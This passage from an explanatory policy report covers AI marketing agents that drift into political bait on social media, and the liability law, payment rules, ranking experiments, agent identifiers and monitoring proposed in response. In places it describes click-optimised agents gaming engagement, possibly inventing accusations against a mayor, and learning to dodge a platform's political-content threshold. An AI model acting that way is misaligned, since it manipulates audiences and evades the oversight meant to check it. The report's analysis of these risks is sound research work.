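The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for harm to political debate. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

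Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026, but none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still learn that jokes about the mayor attract clicks, so neither approach suits the sellers' case.

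The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The move from bread to politics is unintended in the ordinary sense, and an agent that invented a bribery accusation against the mayor would have acted against a third party. It is difficult to identify a third party harmed by an honest joke, let alone the harm. If courts read "against" to require an identifiable victim, the draft would cover the worst individual posts but miss the aggregate effect. If they read it more broadly, they would have to decide how much of the change in the feed came from each developer's model.

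### What each party owes

| Party | Main duties in the EU | Main duties in California | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written public-interest text; label political advertising | Don't deceive people in order to sell; don't use a bot to deceive people into a purchase or vote | Honest bait posted for clicks |
| Supplier of the marketing agent | Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Don't deceive customers | Default instructions that push thousands of shops the same way |
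| Model developer | Mark AI output; assess systemic risks of the most powerful models | Publish safety plans for catastrophic risks, if its models are large enough | Gradual effects on debate |
| Social network | Assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, if it has over 45 million EU users | None specific to lawful political bait | Smaller networks, and effects spread across several networks |

The sellers can comply with all of these rules without changing their posts. A European regulator could start with the network, but a Californian regulator would first have to find deception.

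### Is the gap a fault?

There is a good case for not restricting the sellers. A bakery owner who dislikes the parking plan is entitled to mock it, with or without software, and readers are entitled to read the joke. If its legality depended on how many other shops were making similar jokes, no owner could know in advance whether a post was allowed, and most would avoid politics.

A requirement of intent also limits officials' power to choose which politics to suppress. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Romanian journalists that the Commission doesn't care who wins elections, though it would of course prefer "a European party" (Agerpres). A party that doesn't fit that description could reasonably want narrower rules, even though the remark doesn't show that the Commission enforces the law unfairly. The DSA covers part of this danger by listing harm to freedom of expression among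 the systemic risks (PPC Land, *Systemic risk*), so a platform that removes too much can break the same law as one that does too little.

Supporters of wider duties can accept the owner's right to make the joke and still object to the result. Responsibility is spread across several parties (the "problem of many hands"), so each can have a reasonable excuse and none has to find out how the agents affect the debate. The agents' output is also weak evidence of what their owners want to say, because some owners may never have read it.

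This argument is strongest for duties to measure effects and share data with researchers, which don't require anyone to delete a post, and weaker for duties to change how posts are ranked. Cutting the weight given to replies, as X did in August, doesn't remove posts or single out a party, but it could shrink the audience for an angry and accurate campaign to save a hospital.

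## What measures could reduce the effects, and what is the evidence for them?

Platforms and developers don't need new laws to change which posts earn money, how feeds rank posts, or what agents may do. They can also watch for changes across a population of agents. X and Facebook have changed their payment rules, and researchers have tested new rankings on thousands of people. Most ideas for controlling agents are still proposals.

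### Paying less for bait

One obvious measure is to change how platforms pay for posts, because some operators post about politics only for the money. 404 Media's *America’s polarization has become the world’s side hustle* argues that platforms' payment schemes are "almost entirely to blame" for foreign-run accounts that post about American politics. *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) reports that X's revenue sharing began in July 2023 and paid eligible accounts even for copying other people's posts or deliberately provoking anger.

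X began to restrict these payments in March 2026. Creators who post an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without a label now lose their payments for 90 days, and permanently after another offence. They can still post the videos, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out. The rule applies only to war footage, so it does not affect, for example, a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe.

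Later that month X announced that views from a creator's home region would count for more. That would have cut pay for someone in Sri Lanka who posts about British immigration, but also for honest creators with foreign audiences. Roboin Blog (2026) describes a user in France who writes in English and has 43% of their audience in the United States. Elon Musk paused the plan within hours, according to Indicator's *X planned to rein in overseas info hustlers*.

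In April, X cut payments to accounts that mostly repost other people's material and planned a permanent deduction for accounts that habitually label their posts "BREAKING", according to MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) objects that X was penalising behaviour its own scheme had encouraged.

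In September, X replaced the scheme with its *Original Content Rewards Program*, which pays for views by subscribers and excludes posts that are copied, misleading or "created or posted using automated means". The bakery's agent therefore couldn't earn anything, but an owner who pasted in the agent's jokes by hand probably could, because short AI-written posts are hard to detect. Accounts of political organisations can't join, but a commercial account can still earn money by posting angry opinions about the mayor, because commentary counts as original.

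Facebook has also focused on copying. Since July 2025, it has cut payments and reach for accounts that keep reusing other people's material, according to Tubefilter (2025). Facebook revised its originality rules in March 2026, but Tubefilter (2026) found nothing in them that applies only to AI. Such rules can hurt farms that recycle the same memes, but they do less about AI tools, which can write a new insult for every post.

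Neither company appears to have published figures on whether these changes reduced political bait, but simple arithmetic suggests how far payments would have to fall. In the earlier invented example, neutral posts earned more once a political click paid less than about 77% of what a neutral click paid, so a 25% cut in payments for political bait would be enough to make a farm switch to neutral posts. Closing the farm would take a much bigger cut, since a video that costs $26 to make and brings in $500 remains profitable until the platform cuts the payment by almost 95%.

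A modest difference in rates could therefore lead farms to switch to other subjects without putting them out of business. The lower rate would not affect a real bakery, which makes its money from selling bread. But the platform would have to distinguish bait from reporting, and a mistake would cost a local journalist a quarter of the income from a story about the mayor.

It is also unclear how much money hostile content makes. *The Monetisation of Toxicity* (2024) found that more toxic YouTube videos had fewer signs of money-making in their descriptions. This could mean sponsors avoid toxic videos, but the descriptions don't show what YouTube itself paid.

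### Taxing advertising

A tax on digital advertising would also apply to platforms that don't pay creators. Its effect on the feed would depend on what the platform can do instead of selling advertisements.

Let A(h) be a platform's advertising revenue when a fraction h of its content is harmful. With a tax at rate t, the platform keeps

(1 − t)A(h)

The tax reduces the revenue from every possible feed by the same proportion, so the feed that earned most before the tax still earns most after it. In the earlier hypothetical example, harmful content raised viewing from 6,000 minutes a day to 6,440. After a 10% tax, the platform would keep the revenue from 5,796 minutes with the harmful content and 5,400 without it, so it would still earn more by showing that content.

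A tax on advertising could help if it made platforms switch to subscriptions, which mostly remove the incentive to show harmful content. If a platform can earn $100 a year per user from advertising or $80 from subscriptions, an advertising tax of more than 20% makes subscriptions more profitable. The economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on targeted advertising in 2019, partly to encourage this switch. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggested a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

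Existing taxes on digital advertising are far lower. Austria charges 5%, and Maryland's 2021 law sets rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Governments introduced these taxes mainly to raise money, and there seems to be no study of whether they changed what people see in their feeds. Advertisers may also bear the cost. Google adds a surcharge to bills for advertisements shown in Austria, whatever the advertisements say. Subscriptions would also exclude people who can't afford them, unless platforms kept a free version with advertisements and the incentives that come with them.

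### Turning down the loudest accounts

The evidence about ranking is better, including an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady, Meriel Doyle and colleagues randomly gave each of 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election (*Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, *Nature*, 2026). One feed was engagement-based, like those of the large platforms, and one was chronological. The third, a "diversified extremity" feed, reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post very often.

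The researchers analysed about 20 million Bluesky posts and surveyed the human participants every week. The ranking systems were built for research. There was no separate count of automated accounts among those posting.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. The figure of nearly 80% may describe a different group of posts. People with the engagement-based feed also overestimated how much their network disliked the other party.

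The diversified feed showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement-based one, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The feed did not noticeably change what people posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in the study reacted to divisive posts. A small group of very active users probably supplies most of the reactions that engagement-based systems learn from.

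Northwestern's two descriptions of how the new feed worked conflict. According to the university's news release, the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". If the feed scored posts for toxicity, part of the fall in toxicity follows from the feed's design. If it only reduced the visibility of certain accounts, the result is more surprising, and the method would be easier to defend to people who distrust moderators.

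The chronological feed also showed people less contentious material than the engagement-based one. Neither account gives figures comparing the two calmer feeds, so much of the benefit may have come from not ranking by engagement. Bluesky's users lean left, and the study lasted only eight weeks.

Reducing the visibility of frequent posters would affect content farms and spam bots, but an operator could avoid it by splitting 200 daily posts among 20 accounts. It would miss the bakeries, because each posts only ten times a day. It could also penalise a volunteer who posts constantly during a flood, unless the system made exceptions.

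### Rewarding approval from both sides

Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that people on opposing sides approve of. Suppose 50% of left-wing readers and 2% of right-wing readers approve of an insult, while 20% of each group approve of an explanation of the parking plan. The insult has the higher average approval, 26% against 20%. If the system multiplies the two rates instead, the insult scores 0.01 and the explanation 0.04, so the explanation ranks first.

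X already uses a version of this idea for Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and rate. It fits a model to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. What remains is a note's general appeal, and X shows the note only if that is high enough. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes gets a large slant and little general appeal.

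Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest field test of such ideas in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
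|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change |
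| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Added posts from credible news organisations across the political spectrum | −0.044 standard deviations |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, roughly as much as Piccardi and colleagues found on X. This was partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Empathy, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't change significantly.

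The evidence is weakest for Diverse Approval, the ranking that most closely fits the idea of cross-party approval. It had no clear effect on polarisation, and it used a language model's predictions instead of real reactions from both parties. Uprank Bridging promoted posts based on their writing style, and it had a significant effect only in the version that also demoted hostile posts.

The overall result isn't very secure either. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive by chance about 40% of the time. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but they weren't independent because they shared a control group.

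Smaller studies also show mixed results. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment in which a bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that a bridging algorithm in a simulated feed reduced moral and emotional political posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were.

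Commercial agents would adapt to a bridging feed as they do to any other. Some might write useful explanations, but others might look for a target that both parties dislike, such as a small minority. Similarly, if both parties dislike the mayor, jokes about the parking plan would rank very high.

### Would people leave?

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, calmer feeds changed daily use by only about 20 seconds or less, although platforms often argue that such feeds would lose users. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures cover only computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

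*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials with 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. Making offensive posts less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited or what they read, which is reassuring for platforms. But people kept writing as much offensive material as before.

Other experiments did find that reducing hostile material also reduced platform use. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent about 9% less time on Facebook. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a changed feed led people to share fewer toxic posts, but largely because they looked at fewer posts overall. The drop in use probably depends on the platform and on what replaces the hostile material.

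Milli and colleagues found that a ranking based on what users say they want reduced hostility but might reinforce echo chambers.

### What simulated users can settle

Experiments that give a new feed to only some of a platform's users can't show how the network would develop if everybody had it. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to find out by simulating a network of 500 language-model agents playing American voters, each with a profile based on a real survey respondent. At each of 10,000 steps, an agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from accounts it didn't, and could post about the news, repost something or follow someone.

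Three familiar problems appeared. The agents mostly followed their own side, a few users gained most of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more influence, with an average correlation of 0.11 between partisanship and follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies, in stronger forms than a company would be likely to adopt.

| Remedy | Followers of the most popular user | Effect on political patterns |
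|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | About 8% of follows crossed political lines |
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | More partisan users gained influence |
| Demote popular posts | 132 | No measurable change |
| Promote posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Promote empathy and reasoning | 168 | Partisan users lost influence, and about 13% of follows crossed political lines |
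| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

The percentages come from the study's E–I index, which is the number of follows between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. An index of −0.84 means 8% of follows were between groups, and −0.74 means 13% were. Promoting empathy and reasoning helped most with politics, but it concentrated attention on a narrow set of high-scoring posts.

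Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, where reposts determine whom people discover and follow. They describe their basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, so the chronological version is a better test of their claim. In that version, the political divide remained but attention became much more equal, so ranking seems to have caused a large part of the inequality in attention.

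The simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is among people. A language model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans more reliably than a real Republican would. Repeating the basic simulation with two other models gave the same general pattern, but models trained on similar text may share the same stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point. They didn't measure whether anyone would enjoy the altered platforms, and no agent in the simulation was trying to make money.

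Comparing simulations with experiments on people can show when the simulations are reliable. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, used 13,835 simulated users to test three ways of increasing exposure to news. Adding news had effects similar to those in a human study. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best in the simulation, but the paper compared only the addition of news with human results. A platform could reasonably use such results to choose which experiment to run next, but not as a substitute for running it.

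### Identifying and limiting agents

Giving each agent an identifier is more targeted than changing payments or ranking, which affects everyone who posts. An identifier would belong to one instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session or one shop's agent. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also gives access to information about other aircraft of the same type. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

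In the bakery's case, the marketing company would register the agent, and the agent would give the network its identifier with each post. The network could then group posts by supplier. If 5,000 shops' agents had gradually come to favour the mayor and all came from the same company, the network could ask that company to change its default instructions instead of contacting 5,000 owners.

Nobody seems to have tested whether identifiers reduce political side effects, or whether shops would accept them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that people could steal identifiers or use them to attack particular agents and their users. It also notes that a service can demand identifiers more easily if it deals only with agents. A social network deals with people too, so an operator could run an agent through an ordinary person's account. There is also no technical standard that covers the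 full process by which people delegate tasks to agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

Identifiers also threaten privacy. A council could use them to try to find out who owns an agent that mocks the mayor. The supplier could release the owner's name only on a court order, and the public would see only that software wrote the post. Some speakers would still stay silent because they wouldn't trust the supplier or the court.

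Posting limits are easier to enforce, and agents on Moltbook changed their behaviour at once when the site imposed one. But a limit may not reduce the number of political posts. In the original example, 10,000 shops publish 100,000 posts a day, of which 10,000 are contentious. If the network allows each shop two posts a day, an agent optimised for clicks will keep the two that do best, and one of them will probably be the joke about the mayor. The limit would then remove 80,000 posts about bread and gardening but leave all 10,000 contentious ones, which would make up half of the shops' posts instead of a tenth.

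Developers could look for such problems by testing many agents together before release. A marketing company might run 1,000 copies of its agent, show only some of them their click counts, and repeat the test with a posting limit or a different instruction. Testing a single agent could miss the problem, just as testing one of Gemini's sellers wouldn't have shown that the sellers would ruin their market by copying one another.

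The results would depend on the test audience, though. Simulated readers might not reward the posts that people reward, and tests on real readers would expose them to the material the company wants to prevent. No published study has shown that such a test predicts what happens to political debate after release.

### Watching the whole population

A platform can also watch for drift after release by regularly checking a random sample of posts from business accounts and acting if the political share passes a threshold. In the earlier selection example, that share rose from 5% to 6.4% in one round. With a sample of 10,000 posts from each round, that rise would be more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

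The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. If the platform tests for a rise every week and sounds the alarm at two standard errors, chance alone will set it off about once a year. At three standard errors, that happens about once every 14 years, but the platform will miss more small rises.

An election or a bin strike would also raise the share of political content, so the platform should compare business accounts with other accounts in the same weeks. If the share rises equally in both groups, the agents are probably following the news. If it rises only among business accounts, the platform could investigate, publish the figures and test giving replies less weight for a random group of users.

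Platforms already publish some figures of this kind. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16%, down from 0.19–0.20%. In the same report, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and labelled samples. A similar change could trigger a false alarm about political content.

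No platform is known to use such a threshold for political posts by commercial agents. Agents might avoid it by learning to provoke quarrels over questions that a classifier doesn't count as political, such as whether people who park badly are bad parents. A platform whose revenue depends on engagement would also have a reason to set the threshold high, so outside researchers would need enough data to check it.

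### Who decides what counts as healthy?

Every alternative ranking reflects a judgment about what good debate looks like. Brady defends the Bluesky feed as more representative of what users post, without making "any claims about what is good or bad". But treating users more equally is itself a value, and someone still has to decide who counts as extreme. Stray and colleagues used bridging scores from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and one of their rankings demoted moral outrage, which is sometimes justified.

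Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. But their experiment measured feelings about the parties more directly than it measured the quality of arguments. A feed that made people like their opponents more while hiding an important injustice would count as a success on that measure.

Keeping the existing ranking isn't neutral either, because the platform has already decided that a reply is worth more than a like. Letting users choose between feeds would give them a share in that decision, and Bluesky shows that this is technically possible. But many people never change a default, and most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had kept the ranked feed. If only a minority chose a calmer feed, politicians, page owners and commercial agents would still write for the feed everyone else uses.
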